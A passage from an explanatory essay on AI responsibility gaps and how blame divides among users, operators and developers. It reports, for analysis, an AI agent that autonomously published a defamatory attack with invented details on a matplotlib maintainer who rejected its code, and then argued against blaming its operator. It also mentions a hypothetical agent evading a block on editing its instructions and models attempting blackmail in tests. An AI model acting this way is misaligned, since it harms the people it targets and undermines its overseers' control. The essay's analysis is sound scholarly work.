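4. So someone ought to be responsible for the harm, but nobody is.

Matthias and Sparrow draw different lessons from the responsibility gap. Matthias thinks that society cannot realistically give up learning machines and must find a new way to deal with the gap. Sparrow thinks that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because either nobody answers for the victims' deaths or an officer takes the blame for something the officer could not control. He considers both unjust.

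### Four kinds of responsibility that can be missing

Since people can be responsible in several senses, more than one kind of gap is possible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four gaps, which can occur separately:

| Gap | What is missing | Their example | The tenant's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone to blame for the wrong | A road crash that no individual could predict or prevent | Everyone took care, and he still lost his home |
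| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their reasons to another person | A doctor who cannot explain an AI-assisted diagnosis to the patient | Maya cannot tell him why his name appeared in red |
| Public accountability | A public body that can justify its decisions to citizens | A government that relies on a private company's system | A council houses people by a score it cannot examine |
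| Active responsibility | Someone who sees it as their job to prevent harm, and can do it | Engineers or managers who consider only the technical benefits | Nobody thinks it is their job to check for broken heating |

Matthias and Sparrow were mainly concerned with culpability. The other gaps can arise without software that learns. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how public agencies used to leave many decisions to officials who met citizens in person. Digital systems moved much of that discretion to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies and whose work the public rarely sees. A simple program with fixed rules could have the same effect.

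The gap in active responsibility arises before anyone is harmed. One example is a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that their effects on users' privacy or well-being are somebody else's concern. Another is a soldier who knows that an AI weapon must comply with international law, but who has too little training to ensure this or cannot resist pressure from superiors. This gap may well be the most useful of the four to look for, because people can still do something about it.

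### Harms that are nobody's fault

Premise 1 is not true of every harm, as Matthias himself accepts. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with signals delayed by 20 minutes, and the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is to blame and society bears the loss. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that some AI failures are like this. Bridges occasionally collapse even though their engineers did everything anyone could reasonably ask. If a technology lowers the overall risk, and its makers also keep the risk to each person as low as is feasible, an accident that still happens may be nobody's fault without this being a moral problem.

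Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable. But they point out that engineers already know roughly what reasonable care means for a bridge, while lawyers are still arguing about what it means for AI. Until there is a standard of care for AI, we can't excuse everyone on the ground that they met it. This is a good reply for now, though it would be much weaker if courts and engineers agreed on a standard.

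A collapsed bridge also differs from Sparrow's aircraft because it did not select anybody. Johannes Himmelreich included this difference in his definition of a gap, which requires that nobody is responsible for what a system did, but that a person would have been responsible for doing the same thing. A letter threatening a tenant looks like a wrong, unlike a tile falling off Maya's roof, which is an accident. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, objects that whether a person would have been responsible depends on which person we imagine. A clerk who threatened the tenant out of spite would be responsible, but a clerk deceived about the debt might not be. Königs's own definition of a gap requires only that nobody is responsible and that the system's autonomy is the reason.

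Königs then asks why such a gap should worry anyone. A common answer is that people take less care when nobody can blame them. He replies that careless people remain blameworthy whatever machine they use, so they still have a reason to be careful. Sparrow's answer is that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them "like vermin". Königs thinks this objection concerns what an act expresses, which depends largely on convention and matters less than saving even one life. He doubts that refusing to use autonomous weapons would show civilians respect if those weapons killed fewer of them.

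Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, responds that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The dispute is partly about the word "gap". Königs concedes that if a gap, by definition, means that somebody ought to be responsible, then his view is that there are no gaps. The tenant's complaint does not depend on the definition. Even if he gets another flat and full compensation, he may still want someone to acknowledge that he should not have lost the first one, but he would have a weaker claim to have someone punished for it.

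A bolder reply is that some responsibility gaps are good. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) argues this for choices between moral obligations that nobody can fully reconcile. For example, a doctor has two patients, aged 80 and 50, and the time and equipment to save only one. Whoever dies, the doctor will have failed someone, may suffer for it afterwards and may face unfair blame. A committee could make the choice instead, but then its members would suffer. A machine, as far as anyone can tell, doesn't suffer, so handing it the choice spares everybody this suffering and blame, though only if people then resist looking for a human to blame.

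Ezio Di Nucci argues that people cannot escape responsibility this way. If hospital managers would be responsible for dividing a budget themselves, they remain responsible when they ask a machine to divide it. Danaher answers that a decision to delegate can be right even when the result is regrettable, and that it was unfair to blame people for tragic choices in the first place. He takes more seriously the danger of "agency laundering", in which an organisation uses a machine to hide its own part in what happened. For instance, when people discovered antisemitic categories in Facebook's advertising system, the company cited the complexity of its algorithms, although it had designed the system and earned money from it. Danaher proposes that organisations openly discuss beforehand whether a choice is really tragic, and that social insurance funds compensate people if the result is unexpectedly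 harmful.

Few of the choices in Maya's office would be dilemmas with no right answer. If two homeless families need the only vacant flat, there may be no right answer, and letting a machine decide might spare her the distress of choosing. But if a tenant is withholding rent because his heating is broken, somebody could fix the heating.

### Knowing the risk without knowing the result

Most critics attack premise 2 instead. People can know a great deal about what a system will do, even if nobody could have known that the AI would threaten the tenant in flat 6 on a particular Tuesday. Suppose tests show that one letter in 10,000 will contain an unjustified threat. If Maya's employer sends 240 letters a day for 250 days a year, it should expect about six threats among those 60,000 letters. The chance of a year without any is roughly 0.25%.

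Matthias argues in a footnote that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not help decide who is responsible for a lift's mistake, because it does not guarantee that a given lift won't make one. But people rarely need a guarantee to be responsible for something. An officer who fires artillery near a village does not know where each shell will land, but is still responsible if one hits a house. Sparrow accepts this about artillery but denies that it settles the matter for autonomous weapons, because they are supposed to choose their own targets and the officer would be answering for a choice the weapon made.

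Both can be partly right. Maya's employer could be to blame for accepting six threats a year when better software would have produced one. But the employer would not necessarily be as much to blame as a manager who threatened the tenant in person. Sparrow shows, at most, that nobody bears the heavier kind of blame that such a manager would.

Königs imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle that she can neither control nor predict, without trying to find out what might go wrong. The vehicle injures bystanders. Its unpredictability does not excuse her, since she should have considered it beforehand. If so, a responsibility gap can arise only where people were neither careless nor malicious. Königs then asks what sort of conduct would deserve blame if an ordinary machine had caused the harm, but is blameless because the machine was autonomous. He finds no clear answer among those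 who believe in such gaps.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the lawyer Ryan Calo, who argues that familiar legal tests of what a defendant intended or could foresee may not fit systems whose behaviour emerges only in use. They also stress that many people may be involved. The developer's engineers, the staff who supplied the records and the manager who chose the settings could each do a careful job and still together produce a system that no careful person would have approved. Königs deliberately leaves such cases aside because they also arise without AI. This simplifies his argument, but it excludes the situation a real tenant is most likely to face.

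Other critics start from relationships in which one party is already responsible for what another does. In 2019 Himmelreich challenged the assumption that commanders lack control over whether an autonomous weapon causes harm, and defended the more general idea that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. Sven Nyholm describes people and robots as collaborators, some of whom act under the "supervision and authority" of others (quoted in van Lier, *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*). On this view, an automated car may be an agent of some sort, but the humans who supervise it should be held responsible. Other writers compare such machines to trained animals, whose owners can be responsible for a bite they did not order.

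This fits case 4 well, since Maya sets the policy and can stop the AI. It fits less well when the supervision is mainly nominal. A manager with twelve seconds for each letter has the authority of Nyholm's senior partner but little time to use it. Her employer, who set that limit, seems a better candidate for responsibility.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that there is ever a responsibility gap. As Danaher summarises one strand of his argument, there is no gap if responsibility leads back to some human. If it does not, and the machine is not a fitting target of blame either, then the demand for someone to blame was misplaced, so there is still no gap. This second step seems too quick. Blame is misplaced for an earthquake, but when people have built, sold and profited from a system, the absence of anyone to blame might equally mean that they arranged things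 badly.

### Too many people to ask

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that a person can be answerable for a harm without being to blame for it. His example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be wrong to blame the driver, but it would also be appalling if he told the parents that it was just bad luck and nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that the driver is answerable, meaning that the parents may demand an account from him and he owes them one. On this view, people are answerable for a harm if their actions caused or helped to cause it and they already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

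Many people can contribute to a harm caused by an AI system. In one of Kiener's cases, Carol has designed a self-driving car's software to speed up when the road looks clear, and Dan has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. During a brief gap in the fog, the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan are both answerable, as are any testers, designers and safety consultants who contributed, so there is an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. Kiener follows Michael Zimmerman in denying that each person bears less responsibility when more people share it.

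On David Shoemaker's view, the driver would not be answerable, because people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the driver has no decision to defend or to make differently next time. Kiener's view seems closer to how decent people behave after an accident. However, it covers only answerability, not blame, so the gap in culpability that Matthias identified could remain.

It might not help the tenant much either. On Kiener's account, an answer can be as short as "I did my best, but I failed, and that failure was beyond my control". If ten people each tell the tenant this, they have all treated him with respect, but he still doesn't know why the software put his name in red. There can be many answerable people and still be a gap in moral accountability, because none of them may understand the whole process.

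A tenant may also be unable to find out who is responsible. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two concepts, "epistemic responsibility gaps", which concern knowledge, and "control misalignments". The distinction is useful here because the two problems need different remedies. A tenant who can't find out who is responsible needs records and disclosure, but if his manager lacks the power to change the software, he needs somebody to give her that power.

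Another way to close a gap is for someone to volunteer to take responsibility. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) suggests that a person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, as a condition of holding a prestigious office. Kiener's later paper, *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, examines whether people can take responsibility for harm caused by AI just by saying so. A promise can create duties. If Maya's employer names a director who will hear every complaint about the software, that director owes the tenant a hearing and an apology. It is much less clear that a promise can make someone blameworthy for a wrong they had no part in. The person who signs may also be a junior manager who was in no position to refuse.

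### Whether the AI could be responsible

There would be no responsibility gap if the AI itself were responsible. The best-known case for treating software as a moral agent is Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders's 2004 defence of a "mind-less morality". They start from a very broad notion of an agent as anything that initiates a change in its surroundings. They then narrow it to systems that interact with their environment, can change their state without being prompted from outside, and can change their own rules in the light of experience. Such a system is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, even if it has no feelings or intentions. Van Lier objects that the broad starting notion includes earthquakes, which Floridi and Sanders admit, and that a useful notion would cover only things that can have something "up to" them.

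Rent software could easily meet these conditions, and so could a heating controller that learns a family's habits and leaves them freezing. Floridi and Sanders can accept this result because they separate being the source of an evil from being responsible for it. They would modify, disconnect or delete a harmful program without supposing that it deserves this. Their account therefore helps people decide what to repair, but it does not fill the responsibility gap, because it does not identify anyone who is responsible for the harm.

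Christian List compares AI systems to corporations, which many people already hold responsible in addition to the individuals inside them. In earlier work with Philip Pettit, List proposed three conditions for holding a group responsible: it faces a choice that matters morally, it can understand and judge its options, and it has control over which one it takes. None of these conditions requires consciousness, which a company presumably lacks. List argues that some AI systems could also qualify. An AI that can discuss at length why a threat would be wrong, and can send or withhold one, is at least a candidate.

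Unlike the AI, a corporation contains people who can feel ashamed of what it did, argue for a different policy and resign. A fine on the corporation affects them through its finances. A corporation also has a stable identity, with a name, property and a history, so it is clear which company did wrong. If the AI in Maya's office threatens a tenant, the culprit might be that one running agent, its standing instructions, or a model that thousands of other customers are also using. Deleting the agent would leave identical copies running elsewhere. Someone could give the AI a bank account to pay damages, but the money would have come from somebody, and losing it would matter to the AI only if it cared about money.

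Corporations, which some people look to for a solution, have responsibility gaps of their own. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite large organisations as an older source of these gaps, since organisations, like AI systems, have "no soul to blame and no body to kick".

Opponents of machine responsibility usually hold that AI lacks at least one of three things. Some say it lacks understanding, since software may correctly state that threats are wrong without grasping what makes them wrong. This is hard to test, because we judge other people's understanding by what they say and do, and AI models now say much the same things. Danaher once concluded that if an AI consistently behaves like beings that have moral status, we should grant it moral status too, a view he calls ethical behaviourism. Fisher, in *Fictionalism about Agentic AI*, replies that mental states cause behaviour and so can't be identical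 with it. A virtuous person also acts for the right reasons and with the right feelings, which behaviour alone doesn't reveal. This is a fair objection to treating behaviour as proof, but it doesn't provide a better test.

Others think a moral agent has to be able to care. Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that algorithms are like "moral zombies", which act as if they were moral agents but feel nothing. On her view, someone who could not feel pain or pleasure would not understand what it is to hurt or help another. Psychopaths are a difficult case for this position. They feel pain and pleasure themselves but have little concern for others, and philosophers disagree about how far they are responsible.

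Sparrow relies on a third requirement, the capacity to suffer punishment. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up, give its sensors electric shocks or destroy it, but none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that people would take seriously. If it later turned out to be innocent, they would have to feel that they had gravely wronged it. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it into battle would no longer avoid the loss of a soldier. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls the resulting worry the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

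The requirement that an agent be able to suffer is more convincing as a condition on punishment than on responsibility in general. A person could conceivably be indifferent to pain, money and prison, yet still see that they wronged someone and sincerely try to make amends. It would be strange to say that this person is not responsible. If an AI could do the same, its inability to suffer might not matter so much. Nobody knows how to establish whether any present system sincerely recognises a wrong or only produces the appropriate sentences.

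Sparrow also compares autonomous machines to child soldiers. These children make real decisions, and the adults who send them into battle do not fully control what they do. Yet they cannot grasp the moral weight of killing well enough to deserve punishment for it. Sparrow thinks autonomous machines are likely to reach a similar position between a tool and a person, and to stay there. But most people blame the adults who recruit child soldiers, and blame them more severely because the recruits are children. Similarly, if a machine is too independent to control and too limited to bear responsibility, that seems a reason to hold its owner to a higher standard of care.

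Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that much of this repeats older disputes about responsibility, especially about the reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. If being responsible means being a fitting target of resentment, an AI with no good or ill will towards people is a poor candidate for responsibility. If responsibility is mainly a practice by which people regulate one another's conduct, an AI that responds to criticism might come to have a partial place in it. The first reading is more natural for the culpability that Matthias and Sparrow wanted, and on that reading premise 3 looks sound for existing AI.

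Fisher proposes handling this with a shared fiction. He holds that no AI agent is really a moral agent, but that its developers create a fictional character that is, much as children pretend the living room floor is lava. Within the fiction, the agent can be accountable, and developers can specify when responsibility lies with the character and when it lies with a human. He thinks this could fill some gaps, provided everyone knows it is a fiction. It may help inside an office, where people can say that "the assistant" made a mistake and look for the cause. But the tenant has really lost his home, and he did not agree to the fiction. If it gives him only a character to blame, he is no better off. The useful part of Fisher's proposal is that developers have to specify which humans are responsible.

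### Tasks that nobody asked for

In 2023 van Lier argued that language models do not act alone, because ChatGPT would produce no text without a human prompt. On this view, the model and a person who understood what the text was for produced it together. That argument no longer covers agents that start on a timer or write prompts for one another, so it is reasonable to ask whether an AI that takes the first step also takes on the responsibility.

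Starting unprompted is, by itself, little evidence that an AI is responsible for what it does. A smoke alarm goes off without being asked, and nobody praises it for that. Sparrow ties responsibility to a fuller kind of autonomy, in which an agent's actions reflect ends it has in some sense chosen for itself. In case 3, the AI proposes a letter before Maya has thought of one, but only because somebody wanted the rent. Going first doesn't give it the understanding or concern that premise 3 was about.

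Letting the AI take the first step does change what people can know, which affects premise 2. Suppose Maya tells the AI to "deal with the tenants", and one night it writes to a tenant's employer to ask about deducting the rent from his wages. She never imagined this, but she knew she had left the choice of tasks open. Giving such broad permission means accepting risks she cannot list, which calls for more caution than a narrow permission would. She must therefore be judged by what she allowed the AI to do rather than by what she asked for.

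A real gap in culpability would need a case more like case 5 with better precautions. The developer has tested the agent thoroughly and blocked it from editing its standing instructions. Maya has read the documentation and checks the log every week. The AI gets round the block in a way no competent tester would have thought of, and sends the tenant a threat that night. Nobody has been careless, and the AI is not a fitting target of blame, so the tenant has no one to resent, as they would if a human assistant had sent the threat.

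AI can cause harms for which nobody is responsible, but further harms of the same kind don't stay blameless for long. Once Maya and the developer have seen the agent's first threat, they know it can make threats, and they are careless if they leave it running unchanged. The same is true of Matthias's lifts after the first executive is stranded. A company that responds to every failure by saying that AI is unpredictable knows about the risk by the second or third failure.

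### Whom people hold responsible

Ordinary people may not share the philosophers' sense that nobody is to blame. They may also blame the wrong party, especially if a company describes its product as though it were a person. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) reports a test of this at the University of South Carolina with 157 psychology and linguistics students. The analysis covered the 122 who finished the study and remembered the story.

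All participants read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that recommended a dangerous home cure for the common cold. Several people who followed the advice went to hospital and one died. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the instrument version, the company had designed the model, which generated the recommendation. Participants then rated, from 1 to 100, how responsible the AI, the company and the patients each were. They also rated their own experience with AI.

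The researchers predicted that people with little experience of AI would hold it more responsible, that the agent version would shift responsibility from the company to the AI, and that this shift would be larger among inexperienced people. The average ratings barely moved:

| Who was responsible | Agent version | Instrument version |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
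| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The first prediction, that less experienced participants would hold the AI more responsible, held up well. The evidence for a shift is weaker than the study's title suggests. The effect of wording on the AI's rating just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). The effect was clearer when the analysis accounted for experience. People with little experience held the AI more responsible in the agent version, while experienced people did not (p = 0.032). In the statistical model, the agent version reduced the responsibility assigned to the company, although the company's raw average rating was slightly higher in that version. This reduction was stronger among experienced participants, contrary to the third prediction.

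The two stories also differed in more than grammar, since only the agent version called the advice an error. The sample was small, and most of the students had very little experience of AI (the median rating was 10 out of 100). Read cautiously, the result suggests that wording may influence some people a little.

The ratings for the AI averaged 49, but they were also sharply divided. The most common answer was 0, with smaller peaks at 50 and 100. Some participants apparently thought it made no sense to hold an AI responsible at all, and others thought it fully responsible.

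Other experiments suggest that people's judgments depend on the kind of responsibility they have in mind. Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha (2021) asked people about AI and human advisers in bail decisions. Participants blamed the two about equally for the same conduct and expected both to justify their decisions, but assigned the humans more responsibility for what ought to happen in future. People also seem to respond to who supplied the idea, as in Carro and Lagnado's hacking story. But they may hold a person more responsible for a bad outcome when the person's teammate is an AI.

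None of this evidence suggests that people who read about harm from an AI conclude that nobody is responsible. On average, the students who read about Dr. A.I. gave the company, the AI and the patients a total of about 163 points. The ratings did not have to add up to 100, and to that extent the students' answers look more like Kiener's abundance of responsibility than Matthias's gap. If Maya's employer wrote to the tenant that "our AI assistant decided not to renew your lease", he might blame the assistant a little more than if the letter had said "we", but he would probably still blame the company most.

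## Dividing responsibility among user, operator and developer

People who look for a human to hold responsible may find several. Maya is the user, because the rent software does work for her. Her employer is the operator, because it set the software up, runs it and decides what it may do without asking. The developer trained the AI model or built the software around it, and often different companies do these two jobs. All of them contributed to the letter that reached flat 6, so the tenant needs a way to divide responsibility among them.

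The matplotlib incident of February 2026 is a good case to work through because the victim and the operator both published detailed accounts, and probably no human asked for what the agent did.

### How an agent came to attack a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Maintainers decide which changes to accept. By early 2026, coding agents were submitting so much poor work that the project required a human who could show that they understood each change. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that closing a change request from an account called MJ Rathbun was therefore routine. Willison (2026) adds that the request concerned a small speed improvement that the project had labelled "Good first issue".

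MJ Rathbun was an AI agent running on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers and often leave to work with little supervision. Shambaugh later worked out what it had done from its public activity on GitHub, the site where matplotlib and many other projects share code. The agent worked day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. Eight hours in, on 11 February, it published a 1,100-word attack on him on its own blog, having searched his past contributions and the wider internet for material. It accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom", and it presented invented details as fact. Later in the same run it published an apology, but it left the attack online and kept sending code to other projects.

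The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack and called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find and fix bugs, submit the changes, schedule most of its own work, and blog often so that they could follow its progress. Most of their messages were very short, such as "what code did you fix?" When the agent told them about a comment on its work, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh or reading the post before it went out. After the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it "you should act more professional", and they kept it running until they came forward.

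The agent's standing instructions were in a file called SOUL.md, which Shambaugh reproduced in full. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it was right, and to support free speech. The "only real rule" was not to be "an asshole" or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". The file ended with an invitation for the agent to change it: "This file is yours to evolve." OpenClaw's default template also includes an instruction to update the file, so the operator may not have written that invitation. The operator also did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech were added or changed.

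### How far to believe the operator

Shambaugh considered three explanations and put odds on each:

| Explanation | Odds | Some of his evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or review | 75% | It was active round the clock and wrote long posts faster than a person could; its comments suggest that it received guidance only afterwards |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could have invented the account, and could have sent the agent messages throughout |
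| A human posed as an AI | 5% | Nobody had seen an attack like this from an AI; an early study estimated that people posing as AIs produced 54% of activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents |

These estimates are Shambaugh's alone, and he was the victim, though he set out the evidence for and against his favoured explanation. The round-the-clock activity is good evidence that no human typed everything, but much weaker evidence that the operator didn't direct the attack, since one message ordering it would have left the same pattern. On that point, Shambaugh relies partly on the operator's own account.

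The 75% covers both the possibility that the operator wrote the combative lines and the possibility that the agent added them over time. Some lines contain mistakes that look human, such as "Your a scientific programming God", while others read like AI writing. Shambaugh thinks it most likely that the operator supplied several lines, the agent made some edits, and the operator loosely monitored the result. A saved history of the file would have settled who wrote which lines.

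How the attack came about affects what the operator is responsible for more than whether they are responsible. If they ordered it, the agent was their tool and they are to blame for the attack. If a human posing as an AI wrote it, that person is to blame. If the agent acted alone, the operator is to blame instead for giving it a public blog and combative instructions (or instructions it could make combative), and for telling it not to ask before responding.

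### Control, foresight and benefit

One way to compare the user, operator and developer is by what each could have changed, could have expected, and stood to gain. Gain matters because it seems unfair to keep the benefits of a risky activity and leave the losses to strangers.

| Party | Control | Foresight | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Chose the accounts, permissions and models; could review posts or stop the agent | Could expect public quarrels, though perhaps not this attack | Satisfied their curiosity |
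| OpenClaw's makers | Chose the default instructions; could not switch off copies already installed | Could expect that some of very many agents would misbehave | Wider use of their software |
| Model providers | Trained the models; each saw only part of what the agent did | Knew from tests that models can threaten people who get in their way | Fees, where the operator paid for the model |
| Agent | Wrote and published the post, if it acted alone | Could explain afterwards what was wrong with the post | None that it could use to repair the harm |

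The operator had by far the most control over this particular agent. By telling it "You respond, dont ask me", they removed the one point at which a person would have read the post. They also rotated between models from several providers so that no company could see everything the agent was doing, which made it harder for anyone else to intervene. They then knew about the attack for days and did not stop the agent, which is worse than failing to predict the attack.

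OpenClaw's makers can foresee harm that an individual operator might not expect. Shambaugh mentions hundreds of thousands of computers running the software. Suppose there are 300,000 agents, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of attacking a stranger in a given month. An operator could think it would never happen to them, while the makers should expect about three attacks a month. These numbers are invented, but the difference is real for any widely used product. It gives the makers a reason to choose cautious defaults, such as locking the instructions file until a person approves a change. In this case, the makers are more responsible if the agent added the combative lines in response to an invitation in the template than if the operator wrote them.

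Shambaugh was struck by how unremarkable SOUL.md was, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's safety training. This helps the operator slightly, since a person could write such a file without expecting harm, but it counts against the model providers, because a boastful personality shouldn't be enough to make their models cause harm. He also recalls that Anthropic's models had tried blackmail in the company's own tests, though Anthropic called the scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely. But nobody has publicly established which model wrote the attack. Some of the models people run on OpenClaw are freely downloadable, so their makers can't withdraw them.

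The agent published an argument against blaming the operator. It compared itself with an employee and argued that a boss who gives guidance only after an incident is less responsible than one who urged restraint beforehand. This seems backwards, since the first boss has taken less care. An operator can also take away the agent's blog, require approval for each post or turn the agent off, although the agent suggested that an operator can do little except add a note to its prompt.

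The agent's apology did not help Shambaugh much while the attack was still online, and the operator's was little better. The operator wrote, "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize," according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Because the operator stayed anonymous, Shambaugh could not easily ask them for anything more.

In the same week, the technology news site Ars Technica covered the story in an article that quoted Shambaugh saying things he had never said. Its senior AI reporter had used AI to produce the quotations. The site admitted this, and the reporter apologised under their own name. AI had generated false material about Shambaugh in both incidents, but this time he and the readers knew whom to blame. Shambaugh regards the second incident as an example of accountability working.

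### The person nearest the failure

The operator of MJ Rathbun was also its user and at least helped write its instructions, so one person held most of the control. In a company, these roles are usually separate. If Maya's name is on a threatening letter, the tenant will complain to Maya, who may have had no say in how the software works.

Maya would then be in the moral crumple zone that Elish described in 2019. She would take the blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but operators took a control-room light to mean that it had closed, and they cut back the cooling water. Much of the early blame went to them. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed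 in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but years of automation had given them little practice at flying by hand at that height, and they had to take over when the speed readings were unreliable.

The people in a moral crumple zone may therefore be partly at fault, but it is unfair that their share of the blame is much larger than their share of the control.

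Companies could easily create such positions by following current advice on AI agents. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a panel of 29 experts convened by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group, 72% of whom agreed that governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. The organisers recommend naming a human accountable for every decision and governing the whole system, including the developer and the company that deploys it. SmarterArticles points out that a company will find it much easier to put a name on a form than to govern the whole system.

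Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who used AI systems regularly, and found three arrangements:

- In healthcare, the AI was an assistant. It flagged possible problems on a scan, for example, and the doctor made the final decision.
- In finance, it was an arbiter. It approved or refused loans, and bank staff explained the result to customers.
- In management, it was in effect a manager. Its schedules and recommendations became what everybody was expected to follow.

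The bank staff's position was closest to Maya's. They had to account for a decision they had not made, often without knowing the reason for it. Lee and colleagues call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry". Staff wanted explanations they could pass on and a way to report circumstances the system couldn't detect, such as a bankruptcy that followed a medical emergency. Even people with formal authority could feel pressure not to use it. One participant in the management group said that departing from the AI's choice "feels like the decision that needs defending".

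Sixteen interviews can show that this arrangement exists but not how common it is. Each industry mostly had one arrangement, so the effect of the AI's role is hard to separate from that of the industry. "Accountability" in the study also includes having to explain a decision, which is less serious than losing one's job over it. The bank staff were crumple zones in the sense that they absorbed customers' anger, but the interviews don't establish that they also took the blame when something went badly wrong.

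Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that responsibility should match ability and authority. By that standard, Maya can fairly be held responsible for every letter only if she has enough time to read them, permission to pause the software and someone at the developer who will answer her questions. If her employer has refused her these things, its managers should be held responsible for the letters she could not stop.

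### How responsibility gets lost in a chain

Identifying who is responsible becomes harder when several agents divide a task. SmarterArticles reports that a 2026 framework in the journal *Digital Society* calls this a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility gradually disappears over the steps of a workflow.

Suppose four agents produce the letter to flat 6. The first reads the accounts and passes on "62 days late", but leaves out a note that the tenant disputes the debt. The second drafts a firm letter, which is reasonable for an undisputed debt of that age. The third checks the tone and finds it polite enough, and the fourth sends the letter. Only the first agent made an obvious mistake, and it may have been following an instruction to keep its summaries short. The company that supplied the drafting agent can truthfully say that its product worked.

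Small error rates also add up. If a chain has n agents, each works correctly with probability p, their errors are independent, and any one error spoils the result, then

chance of a good result = pⁿ

A chain of five agents that are each 98% reliable is about 90% reliable, so about one letter in ten is bad. With ten agents, it is nearly one in five. Each supplier can truthfully advertise an error rate of 2%. Only the operator who connected the agents is in a position to know the error rate of the whole chain, so the operator has the clearest duty to test it. In that sense someone is still responsible, although the tenant may not be able to tell who.

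In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Jordi Weinstock, who teaches law at Harvard, sorts AI agents by how dangerous they are and how closely they are tied to someone responsible. He compares a customer service chatbot to a Pomeranian, because it does little harm and has a clear owner. A military AI is a pitbull, and an agent that empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and has no clear owner is a wolf. If an agent creates another agent, Weinstock thinks responsibility still goes back to the person who made the first one. But he expects that some harms will become impossible to trace to any person, and he imagines thousands of layers of agents reporting to one another.

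His example of a fox, which is less dangerous than a wolf but equally ownerless, is an agent that spread false rumours about someone who had rejected its code. If he means MJ Rathbun, "ownerless" is not quite right. Its owner could message it at any time but had hidden the connection, which calls for a different remedy. Weinstock suggests that a bank's website could turn away any agent that lacks a kind of dog collar identifying its owner. Shambaugh similarly wants rules on identifying agents and tracing their owners, with duties for the platforms they use. Platforms could enforce such a rule without controlling the software, but they would need a reliable way to tell an agent from a person, and the checks could affect people who have good reasons to publish anonymously.

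The last step in a chain can also be taken by a human. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a website where AI agents hire people for errands. One agent advertised for someone to meet its user outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. Suppose Maya's software hired someone to post an envelope through the door of flat 6, and the envelope contained an illegal eviction notice. Criminal law generally treats someone who unknowingly takes part in a crime as an "innocent agent" and holds whoever used them guilty instead. Here, the hiring was done by software, which can't have criminal intent, and Maya and her employer may not have known about the notice.

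### A defence that California has abolished

Civil law has fewer difficulties, because courts can order people to pay for harm they did not intend. California has long held people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care (California Legislature, 2025). A company might try to avoid liability by arguing that its AI acted independently. In 2022, for example, a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. When he took the airline to a Canadian tribunal, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him.

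California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the person suing. They may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Civil Code section 1714.46). The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

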